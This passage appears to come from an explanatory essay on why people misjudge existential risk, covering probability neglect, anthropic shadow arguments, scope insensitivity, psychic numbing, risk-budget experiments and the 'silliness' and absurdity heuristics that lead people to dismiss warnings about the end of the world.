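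Probability neglect is consistent with the insurance experiments because in both, people respond too little to the size of a small probability. Those who are afraid treat it as large, while those who aren't treat it as zero. Whether someone gives too much weight to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction may therefore depend on whether the idea of extinction frightens them. The death of all 8.2 billion people is much harder to imagine than an electric shock to your own arm, and people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

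Neglecting probability could also leave people too afraid. Evidence that cut the probability of extinction from 10 percent to 0.1 percent should greatly reassure someone who is terrified of it, but someone who neglects probability would stay almost as afraid as before.

### Dangers without a precedent

In the experiments described so far, the rare event could happen to somebody, but extinction has never happened to humans. According to Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, the journalist Bryan Walsh makes an argument from availability in *End Times* (2019), that people ignore extinction because nobody can remember a case of it. No one has watched an asteroid head for Earth or lived through a disease that threatened everyone, so these dangers seem unreal.

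Availability is a plausible explanation for why people give too little weight to extinction, but it depends on what people can call to mind, which can come from newspapers and films as well as their own experience. In the research on causes of death that Yudkowsky describes, people thought that homicide killed more Americans than diabetes, though few of them can have known a murder victim. If availability were the whole explanation, enough disaster films might make people overestimate the chance of extinction.

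Availability may have more effect on which dangers people think of. In the British survey by Elsey and Moss, published four years after COVID-19 appeared, about four times as many people named pandemics as named AI. This could be because COVID-19 was easy to recall or because people reasonably judged pandemics to be the greater danger, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

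Research on floods gives better evidence that limited experience can make people too confident. Dams and levees stop the small floods that used to come every few years, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. Yudkowsky notes that when a flood does get past the levee, it causes so much more damage that the average yearly damage goes up. Protection from small disasters may therefore leave a society badly prepared for large ones.

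People can be complacent after a narrow escape. In 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which participants judged the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a rover across Mars during a storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar storms took more risks than those who didn't, although both groups were told the same odds of damage.

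It is sometimes reasonable to be reassured by a near miss. Suppose a nuclear early-warning system gives a false alarm and nobody launches a missile. The alarm is evidence that such mistakes happen, but the outcome is evidence that the safeguards work. How people should balance the two depends on how much of the outcome was luck. If each false alarm had a 50 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through ten without one would be about 1 in 1,000, so ten false alarms without a launch would make that risk hard to believe. But if each had a 5 percent chance, humanity would get through all ten about 60 percent of the time. Ten escapes are therefore poor evidence that the next alarm is safe. Failed predictions of doom can be falsely reassuring in a similar way.

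After a disaster, people judge it to have been more likely than they would have beforehand, but human extinction would leave nobody to make that reassessment. Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on a real lawsuit over a flood that happened after debris blocked a city's drawbridge. Participants judged whether the city should have hired someone to watch the bridge, which the instructions required if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Among those told only what the city had known beforehand, 76 percent thought a flood too unlikely to justify any precautions. Among those also told that the flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent.

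### Survivors and their records

Even a complete historical record might make disasters look less likely than they are. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people can only find past disasters that left somebody alive to look, so historians will never find a record of human extinction, however likely it was.

Suppose that 100 planets like Earth each had a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in the last million years, and that intelligent life had a 10 percent chance of surviving one. If 50 of them had an eruption, only five of those would still have observers, while all 50 planets without an eruption would. Of the 55 planets where someone can study the past, five, or about 9 percent, would have had an eruption. The true chance was 50 percent, 5.5 times as high.

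If a disaster has a probability P and observers survive it with probability Q, survivors will find it in their past with probability PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The deadlier the disaster, the more the historical record understates its probability. For example, if an eruption had a 50 percent chance of happening and observers had a 1 percent chance of surviving it, survivors would find one in their past only about 1 percent of the time. If observers could never survive an eruption, they would never find one in their past, even if eruptions were nearly certain. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from history about the probability of such events.

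They think the problem is worst for natural hazards that scientists know mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes. By one estimate, the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago left only about 1,000 people alive, though archaeologists have since questioned whether it was nearly that deadly. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly, so they don't have to rely on counting old craters.

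The argument also matters for particle accelerators. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether an accelerator could set off a change in the structure of space that would destroy the Earth. They argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays with more energy have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would always find their planet intact, no matter how dangerous such collisions were.

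Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already looked for a way around this. If cosmic catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded that such catastrophes should happen less than once in a billion years.

A serious objection to the argument about survivors is that survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, since people are more likely to survive in a world with few of them. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that this cancels out the bias.

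Suppose that geologists study 11 periods of a million years and find one enormous eruption. They want to know whether eruptions happen in half of all periods or in only one out of 11. As before, each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. Among worlds that survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate. This is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But a world has only a 0.14 percent chance of surviving all 11 periods at the higher rate, compared with 39 percent at the lower rate, so survival is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Surviving with a record of exactly one eruption is therefore about 72 times as likely at the lower rate.

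If a coin landed heads once in 11 flips and you wanted to know whether its chance of heads was 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, you would get the same ratio, even though nobody's life depends on the coin. Once the geologists know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none of them killed everyone.

The factor of 5.5 is correct but easy to misuse. Someone who knew that the chance of an eruption was 50 percent should expect only 9 percent of survivors to find one in their past. This doesn't mean that people who find eruptions in 9 percent of past periods should conclude that the true rate is 50 percent.

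*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on an effective altruism forum, makes a similar case with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, play Russian roulette and survive. If you must play again, you should keep the same gun, because surviving is evidence that you picked the safer one. Someone who keeps the gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds. Someone who switches is certain to use the dangerous gun once, so their chance is about 1 in 1,000.

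These objections still depend on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute.

The forum post accepts that the bias could be real, but only if there were a great many inhabited planets and people compared themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Its author sees no good reason for such a narrow comparison. One commenter replied that people must take their survival for granted because they can only see the record of a world they survived in, but later withdrew the argument. On balance, survivor selection looks like a weak reason to think that scientists have underestimated natural risks.

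Humanity's long survival lets us estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. The true risk is therefore almost certainly lower, and they think it is probably below 1 in 87,000. If they are right, and the total risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 a year, human activity must account for nearly nine-tenths of it.

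They also checked whether survivor selection could have misled them. If humans became capable of science through a chance event, the bias would raise their limits by at most about a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have a short history, but ours is long. The bias could be severe only if developing science always took nearly 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

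None of this is very reassuring about human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even if they had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would have had a 45 percent chance of surviving this long. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no record to judge by.

### A risk that people only hear about

People learn about extinction from descriptions, as in the experiments with stated odds, but each student in those experiments was given one definite probability that nobody had reason to dispute. People who hear about extinction get estimates that differ by factors of thousands, and their own answers can fall from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the question changes. Tversky and Kahneman's formula needs a stable probability as its input, so it can't be used to tell whether people overweight the risk of extinction.

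The results on learning by experience partly apply to extinction. No one has experienced human extinction, and that would be true whether the risk were tiny or large, so personal experience will always be reassuring. People may also become less cautious with each year that passes after a warning, as they do after a few rounds of a laboratory game. This is a guess, because each round takes seconds and people have much more time to think about the end of the world.

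McClelland and colleagues found a split in bids for insurance, with some people ignoring a small risk and others taking it very seriously. This pattern seems the most likely to apply to extinction. In the 2018 survey of Americans, 20 percent typed 0 for the chance of extinction within a century, while others gave high figures. When Coleman and colleagues asked people to rank eight issues, respondents disagreed most about extinction. Both results are what you would expect from such a split.

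However, people who bid for insurance knew what they were buying. Nobody can guarantee that a measure would prevent extinction, so someone who would pay nothing toward prevention may doubt that it would work. A better test would tell different groups that the chance of extinction was 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, then ask how much they would pay for a measure that was sure to remove the risk. Anyone who rounds the probability down to zero should pay nothing, whether the disaster would kill a thousand people or 8.2 billion.

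## Why does the scale of the loss count for so little?

Even people who take a small probability seriously may worry roughly as much about a disaster that would kill a thousand people as about one that would kill 8.2 billion. This is scope insensitivity, the tendency to value preventing a harm nearly the same amount however many it affects. The best-known evidence for it comes from a survey about birds.

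### Birds and lakes

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues surveyed people at two shopping malls about migrating waterfowl that died in ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds with wire nets would save the birds but raise the price of oil and most other goods. The researchers asked people the most their household would pay each year for the nets. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in every group.

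Kahneman's explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and answer according to how the picture makes them feel. They picture much the same thing whether the survey mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000.

The answers may be more reasonable than they look. The survey also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. Someone who mostly cared about the survival of the population could reasonably think all three losses were minor. Most households also could not have afforded to pay in strict proportion to the number of deaths, because a hundred times $80 is $8,000 a year.

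Economists use surveys like this to estimate the damage from oil spills, so oil companies had an interest in discrediting them. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that Desvousges and Kahneman both testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson defends the surveys and blames insensitivity to scope on poor design. People may not understand what they would be paying for, or may doubt that they would get it. They may also think the smaller purchase includes the larger one. If five endangered species share a habitat, people asked to buy the habitat to protect two of them may assume they will save all five.

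Carson also disputes Kahneman's famous claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that they would pay about 50 percent more. By 1997, researchers had run more than 30 tests that gave separate groups the larger and smaller versions of a question. Carson argues that well-designed surveys generally avoid insensitivity to scale.

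People can be sensitive to scale without being sensitive enough. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (2012), Desvousges, Mathews and Train point out that the usual test checks only whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, not whether the increase is large enough. They found only three studies that made it possible to judge the size of the increase. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied that the 2012 paper had misinterpreted their study, which was one of the three.

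Carson's point is a good reason not to say that people ignore numbers altogether, but it is weaker evidence that they would respond adequately to extinction. Extinction would kill about a thousand times as many people as a disaster with 8 million deaths, yet people who thought it was only 50 percent worse would still pass the usual test.

### Lives in refugee camps

Studies about saving birds are a poor guide to how people value human lives, because someone can want a species to thrive without caring how many of its members die. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 162 students whether a small country should send a plane with water-purification equipment to camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whichever camp it went to. Students chose to send it 93 percent of the time when the camp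 held 11,000 refugees, but only 59 percent when it held 250,000. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who wrongly thought the plane would save many more lives in a small camp.

In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. About 65 percent set a higher number for deadlier diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. As Slovic (2024) points out in *Valuing life*, this implies paying $1,111 per life for the first disease and $100 for the second. Another 28 percent set the same number for every disease, with a median of only 100 lives, or $100,000 per life.

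Most of the students were more consistent when they saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save. More than 60 percent ranked the treatments by that number, and about 16 percent by the share of victims saved.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated two of the refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment gave the same result both times. In the original version of the other experiment, 54 students compared programs that would save 4,500 refugees with programs for jobs or roads, and favored the refugee programs more when the refugees' camp was small. In all three replications, people favored them more when the camp was large.

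It isn't clear why only one of the results held up. In the plane experiment, the students read what percentage of a camp's need for clean water the plane would meet. The plane might raise the supply from 5 to 50 percent of the need in a small camp, but only from 5 to 7 percent in a large one. Perhaps the students simply followed the percentages.

If people care about the proportion of lives saved, they should be especially keen to prevent extinction, because that saves everyone. But they may see little point in a measure that lowers the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, even though it would reduce the expected number of deaths by about 8 million.

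### Psychic numbing

Slovic thinks people value lives largely by feeling, and that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used the term "psychic numbing" for aid workers in Japan after the atomic bombings, who had to stop feeling to do their jobs. Slovic applies it to anyone who hears about a large number of victims. One more death seems to matter less when many people are already dying, just as a faint light is harder to see in a bright room than in a dark one.

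Prospect theory includes a curve for how bad a loss of a given size feels, separate from its decision weights for probabilities. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues give one estimate of the curve's shape, from a study in which people judged the death tolls of wars. The perceived size of a toll was proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. On this estimate, ten times as many deaths feel only about twice as bad.

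| Deaths | Felt loss (one death = 1) | Share of the felt loss if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 83 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 759 | 51% |
| 6.56 billion (80 percent of humanity) | 1,385 | 93% |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 1,487 | 100% |

Each further death adds less than the one before to how bad the loss feels. The second adds about a quarter as much as the first, and the death after the millionth adds about 1/38,000 as much, so the deaths of 8.2 billion people feel only about nine times as bad as the deaths of 8.2 million. A curve like this might be why, in the city experiment by Coleman and colleagues, thinking about a million deaths first made so little difference to how likely extinction had to be.

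The table is only a rough guide, because it extends a result about wars to human extinction. The curve also depends on how the death tolls are presented. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which makes the felt loss almost proportional to the number of deaths.

An article from the British Academy suggests that people notice differences between small death tolls much more than differences between large ones because of the disasters they hear about. Most deadly events kill few people, and people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. If this is right, one billion deaths and eight billion might feel similar because both are far outside anyone's experience.

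In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister and decide how much to spend on saving people from floods, up to £100,000 per project. On average, participants would spend £13,175 to save one person in Britain and about £14,900 to save five (£2,972 each), an increase of only 13 percent.

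Participants gave about £7 per person for groups of more than 10,000. This figure is weak evidence about numbing, because the £100,000 limit prevented anyone from giving more than about £9 per person. But few participants reached the limit when the groups were small.

The same people read headlines about lives at risk in a brain scanner. Activity in some brain regions fell as the number of people at risk in Britain rose, whereas a larger risk to participants' own winnings produced more activity. This fits Slovic's account, although brain activity is not a direct measure of how much someone cares.

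Slovic also believes that concern can shrink as the number of victims grows. In an Israeli study, people gave much more to help one sick child who needed $300,000 for treatment than to help a group of eight who needed the same amount in total. People who warn about extinction can't point to one child whose life a donation would save.

Slovic takes an example from American nuclear planning, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with the planners in the 1960s. When hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs in the US war plan, the expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Ellsberg, the planners had assigned the more powerful bombs to the same targets without anyone judging the extra deaths to be necessary. They may have been numb to the scale of the deaths, but they may also have thought that a more terrible threat was more likely to prevent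 a war.

### Is extinction worse than losing almost everyone?

If everyone died, the loss might include more than the people alive at the time. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

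*The Psychology of Existential Risk* tested this prediction as part of a series of studies with about 2,500 people. In the largest, 1,251 British participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 percent to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. The researchers then asked these participants which was greater, the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the difference between 80 percent and everyone dying. They counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

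Only 23 percent did. Other participants, whom the researchers had assigned at random, saw different versions of the question:

- In one version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- In another, it killed nobody but left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children.
- A third version used the original outcomes, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. It said that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people and go on to a long future, but not from extinction.
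- A fourth promised that, unless everyone died, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, even if it first had to recover from a catastrophe.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
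| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the original version were too large to put down to chance, except for sterilization in the United States.

The researchers conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. People feel less strongly about zebras, and sterilization kills nobody, so both versions make it easier to think about what comes later. This seems plausible, but even in these versions most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. They may still have been counting the individuals affected, since sterilizing 80 percent of people affects four times as many as sterilizing the remaining 20 percent.

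The table leaves out people who ranked the outcomes differently, for example because they thought living through the collapse would be worse than everyone dying. Counting them would lower the British figures to 19 percent for the original version, 39 percent for the reminder and 67 percent for the very good future, but the pattern would be the same.

Among students at Oxford, 37 percent found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, and 77 percent did when it would deprive humanity of a very good future. The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the original version and gave the usual ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. These people may have taken up the cause because they already saw extinction that way, or they may have learned this view from others who work on it.

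### Bias or moral view?

Most people's answer to the original question doesn't show that they are insensitive to numbers. Killing 80 percent of humanity would cause 6.56 billion deaths, and killing everyone else would add 1.64 billion. Someone who gave equal weight to every living person, and none to future people, would therefore consider the first loss four times as great as the second. Someone whose concern levels off as deaths increase would give the same answer, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

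People who count future lives will disagree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity survives, more than a million times the number alive today. But the number matters this much only if creating happy people makes the world better, which some philosophers deny. When the researchers asked 183 Americans whether it does, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better).

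The value of the future also depends on what it will be like. In that survey, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Someone who expects centuries of misery has a reason to mind extinction less, even if that prediction is wrong.

Slovic describes two defensible ways to value lives. One gives every life the same value, and the other gives extra value to the last members of a group as it nears extinction. Neither gives additional lives less value as the number at stake grows. A foundation that will spend $10 million on one treatment only if it saves 100,000 lives, but will spend the same amount on another that saves 9,000, will save fewer people than it could, which is hard to justify on any moral view.

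Answers that change when nothing important has changed are also suspicious. The reminder gave people little information they couldn't have worked out themselves, yet it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Either many of them hadn't thought about the future, or they took the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. In a summary of *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's views on this question may be relatively unstable. Telling people that the future would be very good is different, because it gave them new facts that could reasonably change their minds.

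The researchers also found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view, but the finding is weak evidence for that, since people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many other ways.

### When survival chances multiply

People who agree that preventing extinction matters most still have to decide which dangers to spend money on. If any one of several catastrophes would kill everyone, humanity has to avoid them all. When the dangers are independent, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

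*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent (4% × 40%). Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent would increase the overall chance to 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 percent to 80 percent would increase it to only 3.2 percent. The improvement of 5 percentage points helps more than the improvement of 40 because it multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25, while the larger one only doubles it.

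To divide a budget well, you need to know, for each danger, the chance s of surviving it without any spending and the amount a by which that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. If a share v of the budget goes to a danger, the chance of surviving it becomes s + av. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio of s to a. As spending raises the chance of survival, the ratio rises too. Once it matches the next-lowest ratio, further money should go equally to both dangers.

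Suppose you have $100 million and face two dangers. Your chance of surviving the first is 10 percent, or 30 percent if you spend the full budget on it. Your chance of surviving the second is 40 percent, or 80 percent with the full budget. You do best by spending $75 million on the first and $25 million on the second, which raises your chances to 25 percent and 50 percent and gives you a 12.5 percent chance of surviving both. If you spend everything on the second danger, where money buys the most percentage points, that chance is only 8 percent.

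Elga and colleagues gave problems like this to 2,072 Americans in three groups. Each participant divided an imaginary $100 million among three possible disasters, trying to minimize the chance that any of them would happen. The researchers told participants how likely each disaster was and how much spending would lower its probability.

Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness on a scale from 0, when all the money goes to one danger, to about 1.10, when each of the three dangers gets a third. In the original version of the task, the best plans averaged 0.83 and the participants' plans averaged 1.03. Participants tended to spend more where money would help more, but they gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model fitted to their choices, participants gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight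 it had in the best plans.

An uneven plan can be much better in theory without saving many more lives. In the example with two dangers, dividing the money equally gives a 12 percent chance of survival, only half a percentage point below the best plan.

The researchers tried two ways of making the problem easier. One group read how much spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the risk. Another group also saw the factor by which spending the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, the most useful figure for solving the problem.

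Neither change helped. Participants divided the money much as before, and if anything their choices were further from the best plans. The correlation between their average choices and the best plans was 0.74 in the original version and 0.52 in both new ones. The multipliers seem to have confused people, since 59 percent of that group failed a check on whether they were following the task, against 35 percent in the original. The analysis included only those who passed.

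Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labeled with the overall chance of a catastrophe. Decision-makers would then only have to choose the plan with the lowest chance. The researchers haven't tested this on policymakers, and real spending is more complicated than in the experiment, where every dollar spent on a danger helped as much as the last.

Forgetting to multiply the chances of surviving each danger matters most when the dangers are very large. Suppose one danger has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and another has a 5 percent chance. Removing the smaller danger would raise the chance of survival from 94.05 to 95 percent. Cutting the larger one from 5 to 4 percent would raise it to 95.04 percent, which is almost the same. If the typical survey answer of 5 percent is about right for all causes of extinction combined, people who make this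 mistake lose very little. Someone who thinks humanity will probably not survive the century has much more reason to care about it.

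## Why are end-of-the-world warnings treated as unserious?

Many people may never give extinction enough thought to misjudge its probability or scale, because a warning about the end of the world reminds them of a film or a street preacher, and they respond to it in the same way.

Several writers have proposed parts of a four-step explanation. First, someone notices surface features of a warning, such as robots, talk of doom or a date for the end. Second, those features remind them of something familiar, perhaps a science fiction film, a cult or a crank. Third, they react as they would to that familiar thing, by laughing, enjoying the story or changing the subject. Fourth, because hardly anyone investigates a joke, they never see the evidence that could show the comparison was wrong.

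Laughing off a warning is harder to correct than an ordinary mistake about probability. Someone who has read about asteroids and underestimated the risk may change their mind when they see better astronomy, but someone who laughed at the warning has no reason to look at the evidence.

### The silliness heuristic

In 2012, a group at the University of Cambridge announced it would study threats to human survival, including risks from future technology. Newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads. One headline was about a "Terminator centre", after the films in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

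Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, discussed the coverage in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. He thinks people use the surface of a message to decide whether it deserves any thought, and dismiss it if it looks silly. He calls this the silliness heuristic, and he distinguishes four kinds of silliness:

- **Epistemic:** the message seems obviously false, absurd or extremely improbable, or seems to lack credible experts and evidence.
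- **Practical:** nothing would change for the listener whether it were true or false.
- **Social:** people connect it with low-status groups, snobbery or the wrong crowd, so taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish.
- **Political:** it has few supporters, discussing it might harm the community, or it offends against values that people hold sacred.

Only epistemic silliness has much to do with whether a warning is true. A scientist could have excellent evidence for a danger and still find it embarrassing to bring up at dinner, and more evidence might not make it less embarrassing. Sandberg thinks even epistemic judgments are mostly quick pattern-matching. People seldom estimate a probability, and when they mention the lack of expert support, they often do so to end the discussion.

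Treating a warning as unserious is easier to defend when it gives the listener nothing to do, since ignoring it may then be a sensible use of time. This excuses an ordinary listener more than a government, which could pay someone to find out whether anything can be done.

Sandberg compares research on asteroids with research on demons. If experts disagreed widely about the odds of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, most people would happily pay astronomers to settle the question, even if the risk were probably low, but hardly anyone would pay for a study of whether summoning demons could destroy humanity. He suspects that many people put AI in the same category as demons. Experts disagree about AI too, but people who have already dismissed the subject never check what experts think.

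He also claims that silliness spreads by association. Anything connected with a silly idea, or similar to one, starts to look silly too. If a speaker at a conference on extinction talks about alien invasion, the audience may also dismiss the virologist who speaks next.

He uses the Terminator pictures as an example of how the press keeps this going. Journalists like the contrast between a staid old university and wild threats, and they don't mind if readers find a story silly as long as they find it interesting. They choose the Terminator because everyone will recognize it, even when the researchers have explained that they are worried about something quite different. Other outlets copy the story and distort it further. The public, including the next journalist, then learns from these pictures what it means to worry about AI.

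Sandberg thinks that education and status don't protect people from social and political silliness, and that important people are often more susceptible to it than anyone else. That seems plausible, since they have more reputation to lose.

Sandberg has little evidence for this beyond a handful of headlines about one announcement, and he did not measure how readers interpreted them. One commenter on the post, who had worked on risk analysis for large infrastructure projects, remembered that people there also quickly ignored "silly" risks. Sandberg replied that when such a risk comes true, people start calling it a black swan, and that they sometimes admit they dismissed it but never admit they laughed at it.

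### Absurdity and the "separate magisterium"

Yudkowsky had already described a narrower shortcut in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). People judge an event improbable when it violates their sense of how things normally go, for example, an egg unscrambling itself or a machine thinking. This is roughly the reverse of the representativeness heuristic, where people judge something likely because it resembles a typical case.

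The absurdity heuristic usually works, since most objects don't float upward when you let go of them. But a helium balloon does, and anyone who can calculate how fast it will rise should trust the calculation. Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong when they let surface absurdity override a known law or other abstract evidence, and when they apply the heuristic to the distant future, where surface appearances change too much for it to work. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling stock in his company, partly because he had said it would soon be possible to transmit a human voice across the Atlantic.

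According to the same essay, people over the last few centuries would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling out whatever seemed absurd. This claim is probably too strong because, as one commenter objected, the absurd-sounding things that came true are a highly selected sample, and many others never happened.

Suppose "absurd" means a 1 percent chance and "I don't know" means 50 percent. A standard scoring rule penalizes forecasters based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, people who say "absurd" score better than people who say "I don't know" as long as fewer than about 15 percent of the things they call absurd come true. If "absurd" means one in a million, the limit is about 5 percent. Calling things absurd can therefore be a decent rule of thumb, though the penalty for a mistake grows with the speaker's confidence.

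Yudkowsky also suspects that an absurd claim bothers people more when someone wants them to rely on it. You may shrug if a stranger says he saw a little blue man in the street, but you will suspect a trick if he says a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold once you hand over your wallet. Warnings of extinction often come with a request for money or new laws, so they may make listeners suspicious too.

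A commenter asked Sandberg whether the silliness heuristic added anything to the absurdity heuristic. He answered that the absurdity heuristic mainly covers epistemic silliness, while people also reject ideas for practical, social and political reasons. He allowed that silliness might be a set of related heuristics that lead to the same behavior.

The "separate magisterium" that Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 is a different explanation, about how people feel about the loss. Someone could find a warning of extinction credible and still not react to the deaths as deaths. Yudkowsky's reason is that people evaluate descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Human extinction would include the death of everyone in Paris, everyone in Britain and the listener's own children. People would be horrified by a proposal to kill any of these groups, but they can discuss extinction "with perfect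 calm" because they know the phrase "human extinction" from novels and philosophy books, where a sad ending is a matter of taste and nobody needs expertise to predict what happens next.

He suggests that the change happens somewhere beyond the death tolls of the worst disasters on record, such as the Second World War, which he says killed 60 million people. He suggests 500 million deaths would be enough to trigger it.

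He had no experiments to support this. More than a decade later, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reported that nobody had yet studied how bad ordinary people think extinction would be.

In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, most participants said that extinction would be bad, which suggests that the people he described are not typical. But around a quarter called it neither good nor bad. Fewer people would probably say that about the destruction of Paris, though the surveys didn't include that question.

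### Enjoying the apocalypse

If people treat extinction as a kind of story, they may also enjoy hearing about it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that people can treat something as fiction even when others present it as fact. He suspects that few people who watched *Ancient Aliens*, a television series about visits by extraterrestrials, were tempted to believe it. Some watched it as skeptics. Others became so absorbed that they might have said they believed it, but Levy thinks they were only making believe.

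Levy suggests two ways to tell whether people really believe what they say. Real believers care about the quality of the evidence, unlike someone who decides that aliens must have built the pyramids because he can't immediately see how people did it. Real believers also change their behavior. Levy cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near. Some expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Yet few seem to have lost sleep, made a point of visiting their loved ones or taken out large loans they expected never to repay.

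The Millerites followed an American preacher who expected Christ to return in the 1840s. Thousands joined, but Levy says there are only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of members abandoning their businesses. Climate scientists who predict catastrophe look much more like people who truly believe their predictions. They hold their evidence to a very high standard, and some are anxious about the future or decide not to have children. Levy thinks it is probably too soon to judge whether the same is true of experts who warn about AI.

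Behavior is a crude test of belief, though. Taking out a loan you can't repay makes sense only if you are nearly certain that the world will end. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of the world ending in December would still have a 90 percent chance of owing the bank in January, and should behave much like everyone else. People also fail to act on sincere beliefs, as many smokers do when they know the dangers and keep smoking. And people have little reason to act on a disaster that nobody can stop. Someone who says that extinction has a 5 percent chance and keeps saving for retirement may still be sincere.

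### A third of Americans expect the end

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, found that what people say about the end of the world is connected with what they want to do about real dangers. If most such talk were make-believe, there should be little connection. Nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans in the survey said the world would end within their lifetime.

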